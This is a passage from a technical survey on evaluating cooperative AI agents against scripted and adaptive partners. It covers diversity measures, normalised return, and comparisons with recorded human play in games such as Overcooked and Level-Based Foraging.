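As an approximate best response to each candidate, they use the teammate that trained with it. They let each pair play and count events, such as onions potted and soups delivered, in the best response's play. The counts for partner $i$ form a list of numbers, $\theta_i$. The similarity of two best responses is the product of their lists, $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$, and the best-response diversity of a set is the determinant of the table of similarities:

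$$\text{BR-Div} = \det(K).$$

If each list is scaled to length 1, every best response has a similarity of 1 with itself. For two partners whose best responses have similarity $s$,

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2.$$

A similarity of 0.9 gives a diversity of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99. If the best responses are identical, the diversity is zero.

The determinant also falls when a larger set contains near-duplicates. For example, adding a third partner to the pair with similarity 0.1 lowers the diversity from 0.99 to about 0.19 if the new partner's best response has similarity 0.9 with the first partner's and 0.1 with the second's. With lists of length 1, adding a partner can never raise the determinant, so the determinant is only useful for comparing sets of the same size.

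If an author applies the formula to scripts without scaling the counts, doubling every count for one best response quadruples the determinant, so the formula favours partners merely because their best responses produce more events. The determinant is also always zero when the set has more partners than there are kinds of event, so an author who counts six kinds of event can't use it to choose seven partners.

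Wang and colleagues had too many candidates to try every set, so they sampled sets repeatedly and kept the best one. Their sampling method, a determinantal point process, draws each set with a probability proportional to its determinant. The partners chosen this way also behaved more diversely than partners chosen for differences in their own behaviour. With scripts, there are usually few enough sets to try them all. Choosing four out of nine scripts gives only 126 sets, so most of the work is in training the nine best responses.

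Best-response diversity guards against leaving out an important kind of partner, but it does not account for how common each kind is. A cook who hides all the dishes may add a lot to the determinant, although hardly anyone plays that way.

A varied set of partners may also fail to separate agents if the task is too easy. Wang and colleagues found that the methods they compared got similar scores in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, and *JaxAHT* left both kitchens out of its benchmark for this reason. Wang and colleagues found larger differences in kitchens with several recipes.

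### Who writes the scripts

A tester using a determinant can only choose among the scripts available, and if they all come from one author, they all reflect one idea of how people play. Barrett and colleagues dealt with this by adding other people's programs to the four kinds of predator they had written themselves. Computer science students had written these programs for a workshop, starting from a skeleton program and improving it step by step.

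Of the 41 student programs, 12 met the researchers' standard of competence by catching the prey within 15 steps on average. The best student program averaged 4.05 steps, compared with 7.41 for the best of the researchers' own programs. It considered every way of assigning the four predators to the squares around the prey and chose the one with the shortest total distance. Another student's program gave each predator a fixed side of the prey to block, a convention that works only if the other predators take the remaining sides.

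The researchers could not have tailored these programs to their own agent. The agent had been given only the four kinds of predator its designers had written, and it planned as if its teammates were one of those kinds. On a 20-by-20 grid, student teams with this agent as their fourth member took 26.47 steps, while teams made up only of one student's predators took 37.83. On the small grid, teams with the agent took 10.26 steps when it planned with just the four kinds, hardly better than the students' own 10.40. They took 7.98 when it also learned a rough model of its teammates during the chase. A later study, *Making friends on the fly*, used more than 40 unfamiliar teams in the same game and seven in simulated robot soccer, all written by independent developers.

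The student programs show what a dozen competent programmers thought would work. Nobody compared them with people playing the game, and the competence standard excluded 29 of the 41 students. An evaluator who also wants to represent weak players would have to keep some of the programs that failed that standard.

In negotiation research, a peer-designed agent is a program that someone writes to capture their own strategy. *Facilitating the Evaluation of Automated Negotiators Using Peer Designed Agents* (2010) proposed these agents as a cheaper way to test automated negotiators and compared how the negotiators performed with them and with people. The method assumes that people can describe how they behave and that describing their behavior doesn't change it.

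In *Evaluating the applicability of peer-designed agents in mechanisms evaluation*, Elmalech and Sarne (2012) compared 31 peer-designed agents with 150 people in a shopping task that involved exploring prices. How closely the two groups matched depended on the setting and the measure. Even where the groups behaved alike overall, their individual strategies differed considerably. Both groups were far from optimal, but the peer-designed agents' strategies were more than twice as close to the optimum as people's. The individual differences are a problem for testing cooperation because an ego agent plays with one person at a time, so it gains little from a set of partners that matches people only on average.

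Some of the evidence is favourable. Chalamish, Sarne and Lin found that peer-designed agents produced a variety of strategies (*The effectiveness of peer-designed agents in agent-based simulations*). Mash, Lin and Sarne report that such agents closely reproduced the distribution of people's behaviour (*Peer-Design Agents for Reliably Evaluating Distribution of Outcomes in Environments Involving People*). Their example is the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. A player who knows how many people would accept each offer can choose a better one. If many people write scripts independently, the number who write a similar script is at least a rough guide to how much weight that script should have.

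Writing a program may change the programmer's strategy. Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon (2014), in *Can Agent Development Affect Developer's Strategy?*, found that people's strategies improved on every measure after they had developed an agent. This could help explain why the programs in the shopping task came closer to the optimum than people did. An evaluator can check for the effect by recording how the programmers play before they write anything.

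All the comparisons with people come from bargaining and shopping, where a strategy may be little more than a rule for accepting an offer. An Overcooked script also needs code for finding paths and getting out of blocked corridors. An evaluator could supply that code and ask contributors only for an order of priorities or preference weights, so that people who can't program could take part.

### Normalised return

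An agent's scores with different partners are hard to compare because some partners make high scores much easier than others. Suppose an agent earns 30 points with a partner that drops half its onions and 150 with a quick, reliable one. If the best possible scores with these partners are 40 and 300, the agent earned three quarters of the available points with the clumsy partner but only half with the reliable one.

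Wang and colleagues proposed dividing by the best possible score, and *JaxAHT* adopted the idea. If $\pi_A$ is the ego agent, $\pi$ the partner and $BR(\pi)$ the best response to that partner, the normalised return is

$$\frac{J(\pi_A, \pi)}{J(BR(\pi), \pi)}.$$

In the example, this gives 0.75 and 0.50. Adding a second agent, B, shows how the choice of measure can change a ranking.

| Agent | Score with clumsy partner | Score with reliable partner | Average score | Average normalised return | The same, if the evaluator takes 300 for 200 |
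|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 150 | 90 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| B | 20 | 210 | 115 | 0.600 | 0.775 |

B has the higher average score because agents can earn far more points with the reliable partner, so scores with that partner largely determine the average. A adapts better to the clumsy partner, which gives it the higher normalised return.

The two measures suit different purposes. The average score estimates how much a team will produce, provided that the partners represent people in the right proportions. The normalised return measures how well the agent uses whichever partner it gets, but it can be unstable when the best possible score with a partner is low. If that score is 2 points, one lucky point changes the ratio by 0.5, and if it is zero, the ratio is undefined.

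#### When the best possible score is too low

The last column of the table shows what happens if the evaluator underestimates the best score with the reliable partner as 200. Both agents' returns rise, and B overtakes A. B's return with that partner is now 1.05, which reveals the mistake because no return should exceed 1. If B had scored 190, the evaluator would not have had this sign of the mistake.

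For most of its partners, *JaxAHT* estimated the best possible score by training a new agent with that partner alone for 10 million timesteps. It then tested each of these agents with every partner and recorded the highest score for each partner, but some agents in its benchmark later beat these estimates. *JaxAHT* suggests that those agents benefited from transferring what they had learned from training with many partners, while an agent that starts from scratch with a difficult partner may never find a good way to play.

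Underestimates are therefore likely to be worst for the most difficult partners, where they make an ego agent's adaptation look better than it is. Before calculating the benchmark results, *JaxAHT* raised its estimates to the highest scores any agent had achieved. But published returns then go out of date whenever a new agent sets a record, and the highest of many noisy averages may be partly due to luck. Evaluators should publish the best-response scores alongside the ratios so that others can recalculate the ratios.

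If a script is simple enough, its author can avoid the problem by also writing the ideal teammate for it, as *JaxAHT* did for some of its foragers.

### What an average hides

Knott and colleagues' unit tests show how much an average can hide. The tests cover ten kinds of situation in four kitchens. Some concern the state of the kitchen, such as when someone has left a finished soup on a counter. Others concern the partner's behaviour, such as when the partner is holding the same object as the ego agent and is closer to where it belongs. In the hardest tests, the ego agent has to notice from past behaviour that its partner is acting at random or not at all. Each test has several starting positions, and the score is the proportion of successes over 50 attempts.

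Knott and colleagues also ran these tests on their stand-ins for people, putting each in the ego agent's place. The table compares their best clones with a script whose settings they fitted to human play.

| | Clone | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward with validation partners | 71.8 | 77.7 |
| Tests of unusual kitchen states | 21% | 81% |
| Tests of unusual partner behaviour | 45% | 74% |
| Tests that also require memory | 29% | 53% |

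The script's average reward was only 8 per cent higher, but it passed nearly four times as many tests of unusual kitchen states. A cook seldom finds a counter full of misplaced dishes in ordinary games, so failing to deal with one barely lowers the average. The tests are demanding but not unreasonable, since the same kind of script, with its settings at their most capable, passed 86, 95 and 75 per cent of the tests in the three groups.

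Unit tests need a response that is clearly right, so they can't replace a set of partners. When a soup needs one more onion and will soon need a dish, and the partner's hands are empty, the agent's best choice depends on which job the partner prefers. An agent could pass every unit test and still fail to work out which job its partner prefers.

The method of averaging also affects the score. Wang and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores to reduce the effect of outliers. Suppose an agent has normalised returns of 0 with two partners, 0.8 with four and 0.9 with two. Its ordinary mean is 0.63, and its interquartile mean is 0.80. The interquartile mean does not reflect the agent's complete failure with a quarter of its partners. Wang and colleagues also advise reporting the spread of scores. With a dozen scripts, an evaluator can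 list the score with each one, so that readers can see which partners the agent did badly with.

### Checking that a set is varied

*JaxAHT* used two methods to check that its partners differed. The first was a cross-play matrix. Each row is a partner, each column is an agent trained as the best response to one of the partners, and each cell shows the normalised return the two earn together. If every partner needs its own response, scores should be high on the diagonal, where each partner meets its own best response, and lower elsewhere. The scores generally followed this pattern, but some blocks off the diagonal were also high, especially among partners trained by the same method. The partners in such a block add less to the test than the same number of distinct partners would.

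A low score off the diagonal may mean that the partners play differently, or that they play alike but their best responses are so fragile that a small change makes them fail. To tell these apart, *JaxAHT* trained a neural network to recognise which partner and best response had produced a recorded game, then plotted the network's internal representation of each game on a two-dimensional map. In Coordination Ring, games by different pairs mostly fell in separate regions.

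This map is weaker evidence than the matrix. It was meant to rule out the possibility that two partners behaved identically, but the network was given both players' actions, so it could have recognised a game from the best response alone. Training the network to tell the pairs apart also tends to exaggerate small differences. Yu and colleagues made a simpler and fairer comparison by having every partner play with the same agent and counting events.

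Like Yu and colleagues' counts, both of *JaxAHT*'s checks measure variety and not likeness to people.

*JaxAHT* then used its partners to compare training methods in two sizes of foraging grid, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi. Methods of the same type got the same amount of practice. No method was best everywhere. A component that summarised the partner's behaviour so far helped agents in Overcooked, made little difference in foraging and lowered scores in small Hanabi. *JaxAHT* attributes the difference to Overcooked's division of labour, which makes the right response depend strongly on who the partner is. Researchers who tested the component in only one game could have reached opposite conclusions about it, depending on which game they used.

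### A set that barely separated the agents

Jing and colleagues' benchmark shows what can go wrong when the scores lack a reference point. It uses OvercookedV2, in which each cook sees only the 25 squares around it, the recipe changes after each correct delivery, and serving the wrong soup costs 20 points. The ego agents trained only with partners produced by reinforcement learning. Their main test used four families of scripts, with five settings of each:

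- *Recipe-aware* cooks check which soup the kitchen needs and try to follow the recipe.
- *Territory* cooks keep to one part of the kitchen. Some settings make them lazy, or have them block narrow passages or hoard ingredients.
- *Assembly-line* cooks fetch ingredients, plate and deliver, or switch between the two jobs.
- *Utility-greedy* cooks weigh the value of eight possible goals against distance and pursue the best.

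Jing and colleagues list the families from least to most able to work without help. They tested two transformer models, Algorithm Distillation (AD) and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which should adapt to a partner from the record of their games together, without further training. For comparison, they tested an ego agent that acted at random. The table averages their results over the six kitchens where the models had trained.

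| Partner | AD | DPT | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Territory | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Assembly-line | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Utility-greedy | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| All four | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Scores in four of the six kitchens reflect the scripts more than the agents, which weakens the evidence from the overall averages that the models learned almost nothing useful. With the utility-greedy cooks, both models averaged 40 points in these kitchens and the random agent averaged between 35 and 40, so the random agent's 25.6 points with those cooks mostly measure what the cooks can do alone. With the recipe-aware and territory cooks, both models averaged zero in the same four kitchens.

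Most of the differences come from the other two kitchens. In one, AD averaged 5.5 points and DPT 9.1, while the random agent earned almost nothing. In the other, the random agent scored zero, while AD and DPT lost 7.9 and 15.9 points, presumably by serving the wrong soup. Both models scored at least slightly higher than the random agent in five of the six kitchens, but their losses in the sixth cancelled most or all of that lead.

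The models did not improve with practice, which is Jing and colleagues' stronger evidence against them. Over 100 games with the same partner, the models scored about the same in the last 20 games as in the first 20. Even this result is hard to interpret without best-response scores, because if it is impossible to score with a particular territory cook, even the best agent would stay at zero.

The models did moderately better with held-out partners produced by reinforcement learning, but still showed no strong improvement from game to game. Jing and colleagues regard these partners as an easier test because they resemble the ones from training. The partners may also have been better cooks, since the procedure for producing them discarded any that had averaged 20 points or less in training, and raw scores can't separate the two explanations.

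Dividing by the best-response score would help, but it would still give an agent credit for points that its partner earned alone. An evaluator can remove these by also subtracting the score of a random agent:

$$\frac{J(\pi_A, \pi) - J(\text{random}, \pi)}{J(BR(\pi), \pi) - J(\text{random}, \pi)}.$$

In one of the kitchens, the models scored 40.0 with the utility-greedy cooks and the random agent scored 38.8. If the best response could earn 60, the ordinary normalised returns would be 0.67 and 0.65. On the adjusted scale, the random agent would get zero and the models would get 0.06.

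## Checking whether a script behaves like people

A normalised return can be accurate even when the scripted partners behave unlike anyone the ego agent will meet. To check whether a script behaves like people, an evaluator has to compare its play with recordings of people playing the same game.

### Recording comparable play

The people and the script need to play with the same rules, kitchen and speed. When Yu and colleagues ran games with people, they made the AI agents idle for seven timesteps before every action, because participants disliked a much faster partner that left them little to do. A script that acts on every timestep could take eight times as many actions as an agent slowed this way, so its event counts would look inhuman even if it made all the same choices as a person.

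The partners also have to be comparable, since how much a person cooks depends on who else is in the kitchen. If the people played in pairs and the script played with a copy of itself, a difference in behaviour could come from the script or from its partner. The cleanest solution is to have the script replace one person in some of the sessions. Pairing it with a clone of the recorded players is easier, but the clone's faults will affect the comparison.

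Practice also affects how people play. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes a tool for running such experiments in a web browser and reports two Overcooked studies. Pairs of people improved from game to game. Teams of a person and an AI agent performed about equally well throughout, but the number of soups each partner delivered varied. An evaluator should therefore record how many games a person has already played, and shouldn't assume that a steady team score means steady behaviour.

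If the evaluator uses some of the recordings to adjust the script's speed or preferences, the final comparison has to use people whose games played no part in the tuning. Holding back some games from each person isn't enough, because people repeat their habits. A script tuned to someone's first five games will probably fit the sixth too, even if it doesn't fit anyone new.

### Comparing the spread as well as the average

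Suppose that half the people in the recordings do all the cooking and the other half do none. A script that does half the cooking in every game matches the average exactly but plays like none of them. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, used a measure that detects this, called energy distance. It combines three averages:

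$$\text{energy distance} = 2\,d_{PS} - d_{PP} - d_{SS}.$$

$d_{PS}$ is the average difference between a random person and a random stand-in, $d_{PP}$ is the average difference between two random people, and $d_{SS}$ is the average difference between two random stand-ins. The first term measures how far apart the two groups are, and the other two subtract the variation within each group. In the example, every person is 0.5 away from the script, two random people differ by 0.5 on average, and the script never differs from itself. The distance is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If the evaluator replaces the script with two others, one that does all the cooking and one that does none, all three averages are 0.5 and the distance falls to zero.

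Energy distance has no natural scale, so Simmons and colleagues also split the people at random into two halves many times and measured the distance between the halves. If a set of stand-ins is no further from people than the halves usually are from each other, the chosen features don't distinguish the stand-ins from the people.

The result depends heavily on those features. The most useful features for testing cooperation, such as which ingredient a player uses or where they leave dishes, are those that change what a good teammate should do. Rates and proportions are safer than raw counts, which rise with the length of the game.

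### Event counts and role shares

Yu and colleagues made a simple comparison of this kind to check their cloned partners. For each player in each game, they calculated two shares:

$$\text{cooking share} = \frac{\text{onions the player put into pots}}{\text{onions both players put into pots}}, \qquad \text{delivery share} = \frac{\text{soups the player delivered}}{\text{soups both players delivered}}.$$

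Yu and colleagues plotted one share against the other for the human games that Carroll and colleagues recorded and for games played by the clones, in Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The clones covered only part of the area that the people covered, so some ways people divided the work never came up in tests with clones. Yu and colleagues judged this by eye and didn't calculate how much of the human range was missing.

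They plotted no scripts, but adding one would take little work. The evaluator would have the script play many games from both starting positions, with people or with a clone of people, and plot its two shares for each game. A copy of the script won't always work as the partner. Two copies of *Onion Placement*, for example, never deliver anything, so their delivery shares would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

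The rules of Yu and colleagues' scripts already suggest roughly where the points would fall, if the partner both cooks and serves.

| Script | Cooking share | Delivery share |
|---|---|---|
| *Onion Placement* | High | 0 |
| *Delivery* | 0 | High |
| *Onion Placement and Delivery* | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| *Dish Everywhere* | 0 | 0 |

Most of these scripts would lie along the edges of the plot. That may be realistic, since people may well specialise in kitchens such as Asymmetric Advantages. The evaluator needs to check what proportion of people have a script near them, which shows how much of human play the set covers, and what proportion of scripts have a person near them, which shows how much of the set is like human play. A reasonable standard for "near" is how much one person's play varies from game to game.

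Role shares leave out much of what a cook does. *Dish Everywhere*, which covers the counters in dishes, has the same position on the plot as a cook who stands still all game, because both shares are zero for each. Counting more kinds of events would separate these two. But counts don't record the order of events, so they can't distinguish a cook who fetches a dish while the soup is cooking from one who waits until it is ready.

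### The probability of recorded actions

A finer test goes through the recordings move by move and finds the probability that the script's policy $\pi$ gives to each action the person took. The usual summary is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the person's action in state $s_t$ and $T$ is the number of actions. Lower is better. Guessing evenly among Overcooked's six actions gives a loss of $\ln 6$, or 1.79.

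A script that never acts at random gives its chosen action a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0. A single disagreement makes the loss infinite, so a script that agrees with a person on 999 moves out of 1,000 gets the same result as one that never agrees. The evaluator can fix this by assuming that the script picks one of the six actions at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The chosen action then has probability $1 - 5\varepsilon/6$, and each of the others has $\varepsilon/6$. The table shows the loss for a script that agrees with a person on seven moves out of ten.

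| Error rate $\varepsilon$ | Probability of the script's choice | Probability of each other action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.002 | 1.92 |
| 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.79 |

The script predicts the person's move correctly 70 per cent of the time, but with an error rate of 0.01 it does worse than guessing because it gives far too little probability to the person's actual move when it is wrong. The best error rate is 0.36, which gives the actions the script doesn't predict a total probability of 30 per cent, matching how often the script and the person disagree. The evaluator should fit this rate on the tuning group and keep it fixed for the other groups.

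The error term covers every difference between the script and the person, many of which are deliberate choices rather than mistakes. A cook that really acted at random on 36 per cent of timesteps would play very badly. If the script plays without the error term in the test, the loss applies to a slightly different partner.

#### Errors that people repeat

An error term of this kind also assumes that each error is independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested that assumption on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of human pairs in three kitchens. One of their models, called "noisily rational", favours actions that lead to high rewards but makes unrelated errors at different moments. Neither this model nor an agent trained by self-play predicted people's actions better than random guessing.

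Their own model assumes that each person has a fixed policy, and that policies which score well are more common:

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model favours high scores. As a game goes on, the model gives more weight to policies that fit what this person has done so far. The model predicted people nearly as well as a clone did, although it wasn't trained on human play beforehand and learned from less than three minutes of each person's game. Laidlaw and Dragan show people returning to the same position several times in a game and taking the same poor action each time. The noisily rational model kept predicting a better action, while their model adjusted its predictions.

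An evaluator can apply the same idea to a set of scripts by scoring each person's whole record against the set. If script $k$ has weight $w_k$ and policy $\pi_k$, the probability of the record is

$$\sum_k w_k \prod_{t} \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Suppose someone walks clockwise around Coordination Ring on ten laps in a row. If a script picks a direction at random for each lap, the probability of this record is about 0.001. Under an equally weighted set of one clockwise and one anticlockwise script, it is 0.5. Fitting the weights to a large group of people also gives an estimate of how common each style of play is, which an equally weighted average can't provide. For scripts that choose sub-tasks with a softmax, Laidlaw and Dragan's result is a reason to draw each partner's preferences once and keep them fixed, instead of using a high temperature to imitate human variety.

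#### Good predictions from a bad partner

Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi challenge includes an optional test of how well agents predict human moves. The table shows some of the two-player results alongside the agents' scores with the challenge's human-like partners.

| Agent | Average score | Loss on human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone of the small dataset | 19.4 | 10.82 |
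| Clone of the small dataset | 2.1 | 0.86 |

The clone predicted people's moves best but played worst. The test checks one move at a time from positions that people reached, so the clone never had to play on after its own mistakes. The best response was a good teammate, but its loss was far higher than the 3.0 expected from guessing evenly among a player's 20 possible moves. Putting nearly all its probability on its own choices could explain such a high loss, though Dizdarević and colleagues don't give a cause. Loss on this test therefore isn't a reliable guide to whether a partner can get through a game or be a good teammate.

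Counting exact matches can also be too strict, because a position often allows several sensible moves. The challenge's finished two-player partners ranked the human move first 63 per cent of the time and in their top four 95 per cent of the time.

In a real-time game where a person acts on only one timestep in four, a script that always predicts "stay" will be right 75 per cent of the time. An evaluator should therefore report the loss separately for the timesteps on which the person acted.

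### Judgements by human observers

People can also judge the script directly. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) reports that the most common way to assess how human a game character seems is a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell people from machines. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) collected hundreds of judgements of videos of people and AI agents navigating a video game. Judges couldn't reliably tell the team's agent from a person, but they could pick out the simpler agents used for comparison.

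*The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* (2010) notes that judges who play can test a character, while judges who only watch can notice more details. For a scripted cook, it makes sense to use both kinds of judge. Someone watching may spot that the cook turns around the instant a soup is ready, and someone playing can block a doorway to see what the cook does. Judges should also rate real people without knowing which players are real, since they will mistake some people for machines.

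Timing can reveal that a player is a program before its choices do. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) addressed this in Hanabi by giving all players random usernames and making the AI agents pause before each move, usually longer when the choice was less clear.

A script can pass such a test because the test is small. If judges' true accuracy at picking out the script is 60 per cent, an experiment with 50 judgements has only about a one-in-four chance of showing a significant difference from guessing. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) adds that human judgements take a lot of effort and are too coarse to capture finer aspects of behaviour, and proposes training a program to predict those judgements. Neither human judges nor such a program, looking at one game at a time, would notice that a whole set of scripts plays like the same person.

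### Partners with human-like limits

Simmons and colleagues tried to make partners behave more like people by limiting what they could perceive and how fast they could act. In their version of Lunar Lander, two players have to land a spacecraft between two flags. One controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The partners were trained by reinforcement learning, not scripted, but the limits apply to the information a partner receives and the keys it presses, so they could be added to a scripted partner too.

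The researchers took the limits from published measurements of human reactions and perception. Each partner got its own values.

| Limit | Range across partners |
|---|---|
| Average time to process what is on the screen | 80–110 ms |
| Average time to carry out a key press | 60–80 ms |
| Average pause before another new action | 120–150 ms |
| Shortest possible key press | 80 ms |
| Proportion used to set the smallest noticeable change in tilt | 4.5–8% |
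| Proportion used to set the smallest noticeable change in speed | 7–11% |

Individual delays vary around these averages, with an occasional long one to represent a lapse of attention. The partner doesn't register very small changes until they add up. Within these limits, every partner tries to maximise the same reward. Simmons and colleagues chose this over private rewards because they think hand-picked preferences reflect the designer's ideas more than real human variety.

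To compare the partners with people, the researchers had 20 colleagues who were new to the game each play ten games alone, controlling all the thrusters. Then 45 limited and 45 unlimited agents played from the same starting positions. The researchers measured 22 features, such as how long players held each key and how fast the craft was moving at the end.

The energy distance from the human group was 4.12 for the limited agents and 7.41 for the unlimited agents. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average, and 95 per cent of the splits gave a distance between 0.57 and 3.03. The limits clearly made the agents behave more like people, but the agents could still be distinguished from them. Simmons and colleagues trust the ranking of the two agent groups more than the exact distances, because each half of the human group contained only ten people.

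| | People | Limited agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Average main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Standard deviation of main-engine press between players | 171 ms | 49 ms | 42 ms |
| Time with no key pressed | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Average length of each idle spell | 321 ms | 196 ms | 49 ms |
| Delay before correcting a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
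| Average score | 77 | 109 | 286 |
| Standard deviation of score between players | 211 | 50 | 8 |

Matching people on one feature is weak evidence that a script behaves like them. Unlimited agents pressed no keys for almost exactly as much of the game as people did, but their idle periods were less than a sixth as long.

The limited agents reproduced the length of people's side-thruster presses almost exactly, but missed much of the variation between people in other features. People varied more than three times as much as the limited agents in how long they held the main engine, and more than four times as much in their scores. Part of this gap may come from averaging, since each limited agent played every starting position three times and each person only once. But that could reduce the agents' spread by a factor of about 1.7 at most, so it can't explain the whole gap.

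A difference in skill is a more likely explanation. In the pilot, people tended either to land consistently or to succeed rarely, whereas all the agents had trained at length. The limits slow an agent's reactions and make its perception imperfect, but it still knows how the craft responds, which a beginner has yet to learn. People took more than twice as long as the limited agents to correct a tilt, which fits this explanation.

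The pilot also didn't show how the agents respond to a teammate, because everyone played alone. Simmons and colleagues have planned a larger study with 100 people. Each participant will play 20 games alone, 20 with each of four types of AI agent in random order, and 20 more alone. One type trained with the limited partners, and the other three trained with more conventional ones. Each type will include ten separately trained agents, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run. The study mainly aims to test whether people's scores rank the four types in the same order as games with artificial partners did. The solo games should also provide a much better sample for repeating the behavioural comparison. When the paper appeared in October 2026, the study had ethical approval but hadn't yet taken place.

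### Human data for the foraging scripts

For Level-Based Foraging, an evaluator can start with the recordings of human play that *JaxAHT* has released. Each of the 180 people recruited online played two practice games and eight recorded ones with a bot teammate. The game had four versions, which combined a small or large grid with food of equal or varying levels. Filtering left 1,299 of the 1,440 recorded games.

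An evaluator can use these recordings to test the rules behind the foraging scripts. Each time a person heads for a food item, the evaluator can check whether that item was the closest to the person, the closest to the teammate or the one with the lowest level, and count how often each greedy rule predicts the choice. A person who passes nearby food to finish a row looks more like a sequential script. Because the recordings include eight games from most participants, the evaluator can also check whether people keep to one rule, and can set aside all the games of some participants for the final test.

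The filter limits what the data can show about weak players. It removed participants if more than 35 per cent of their actions failed, if more than 15 per cent of their actions were idle, or if they scored zero in at least five of their eight games. This sensibly excludes people who weren't trying, but it may also exclude people who were confused. Evaluators also can't use the filtered games to find out how common idle partners are.

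More seriously, nobody in the study played with another person. For each game, the program picked a bot at random from the sequential, greedy and "entitled" scripts and one agent trained by self-play. People's behaviour was therefore partly a response to scripts. Someone paired with the entitled forager has to walk to the food first, because the bot won't approach until they do, so they may look like a natural leader. Where an item needs both players, someone who follows a bot that collects food row by row will also collect it row by row. An evaluator could mistake this for evidence that people behave like sequential scripts.

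To avoid this mistake, the evaluator can put the script in the person's place, with the same bot on the same kind of grid, and compare the script with the person separately for each bot. A close match would show that the script responds to these bots as people do. Finding out how two people divide the food would require recording pairs of people.

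## What human partners do that scripts leave out

The people in the foraging recordings responded to the bots they played with, but the bots followed the same rules with every partner. A script can match people's role shares and predict many of their moves without behaving like a teammate. Human teammates also learn a partner's habits, interpret its pauses, negotiate narrow passages and decide whether they would play with it again.

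### Adaptation

In Carroll and colleagues' study, each participant played all five kitchens with one type of agent, so they had time to learn its habits. In Cramped Room, agents trained without human data always carried a soup to the counter by stepping right and then down, even when a person was in the way and another route was free. People worked this out and kept clear. A script that never learned the route would keep colliding with the agent. If each collision delayed the team by five timesteps, the team would lose 75 timesteps over 15 deliveries with the script, but 15 with a person who learned after three collisions. Testing with the script would therefore understate the agent's score with people. Carroll and colleagues made these observations informally and did not measure how fast people learned.

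Testing with a fixed partner can also inflate an agent's score. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a kitchen where a divider separates the cooks and each of three kinds of salad needs ingredients from both sides. The cooks have 40 timesteps to deliver one salad. Each scripted partner makes only one kind, taking the shortest path to each sub-task in turn. Five kinds of agent that had trained with these scripts succeeded in about 95 per cent of games with them. When the researchers tested the same agents with partners trained to adapt to the scripts, the success rates fell to between 35 and 56 per cent.

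The adaptive partners had learned to wait for the other cook to choose a salad. In 85.5 per cent of their games with a script, they committed to one only after the script did. The five agents had also trained with partners that chose the salad for them. When paired with the adaptive partners, the agents committed first in only 23 to 46 per cent of games, and the two cooks often waited for each other or prepared different salads. This weakness had not shown in games with the scripts because the scripts always chose the salad themselves.

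Games with 25 people gave similar results to games with the adaptive partners. The strongest of the five agents used PACE, the method from *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*. It succeeded in 52 per cent of games with people and 56 per cent with adaptive partners. An agent that Biswas and colleagues trained with adaptive partners succeeded in 80 per cent of games with people and 82 per cent with adaptive partners. The adaptive test partners came from the same training procedure as the ones this agent practised with. That may have helped it in games with them, but it can't explain the agent's lead in games with people. Two agents are too few to establish that adaptive partners predict human results in general.

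Adaptation also takes time to appear. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games of 2,400 timesteps, instead of the usual 400 or 600, partly to compare how well teams adapt within a game. In *CooT* (2025), participants played eight rounds in a row with each agent, and many said the paper's own agent coordinated better as the rounds went on. People learn over eight rounds too, so some of that improvement may have been their own. A fixed script is useful here because it can't learn, so if the team improves over eight rounds, the agent must be responsible.

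Instructions also affect how people play. Yu and colleagues point out that people told to score highly may simply go along with the agent's strategy. They therefore let participants play freely first, so that they could try any behaviour and see how the agent responded.

### Partners that respond

Researchers can keep their scripted partners and add others that have learned to respond to them. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) tested agents with hard-coded partners and with partners that had learned to respond to some of the hard-coded ones. One of their games was a version of Rendezvous with four landmarks, some worth more than others. A hard-coded partner follows one convention, such as always going to the same landmark. An adaptive partner can follow several conventions but not all of them, so the agent being tested has to discover the most valuable landmark that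 its partner will go to.

The table gives each agent's normalised return as a percentage. For an adaptive partner, the study divides the return by the highest score that partner achieves with any teammate whose convention it can follow.

| Agent | Hard-coded partners | Adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with fixed partners | 92.6 | 78.5 |
| Trained with fixed partners of varying skill | 94.4 | 74.2 |
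| Trained in levels, each responding to those below | 94.3 | 81.1 |
| *ConventionPlay* | 96.1 | 88.8 |

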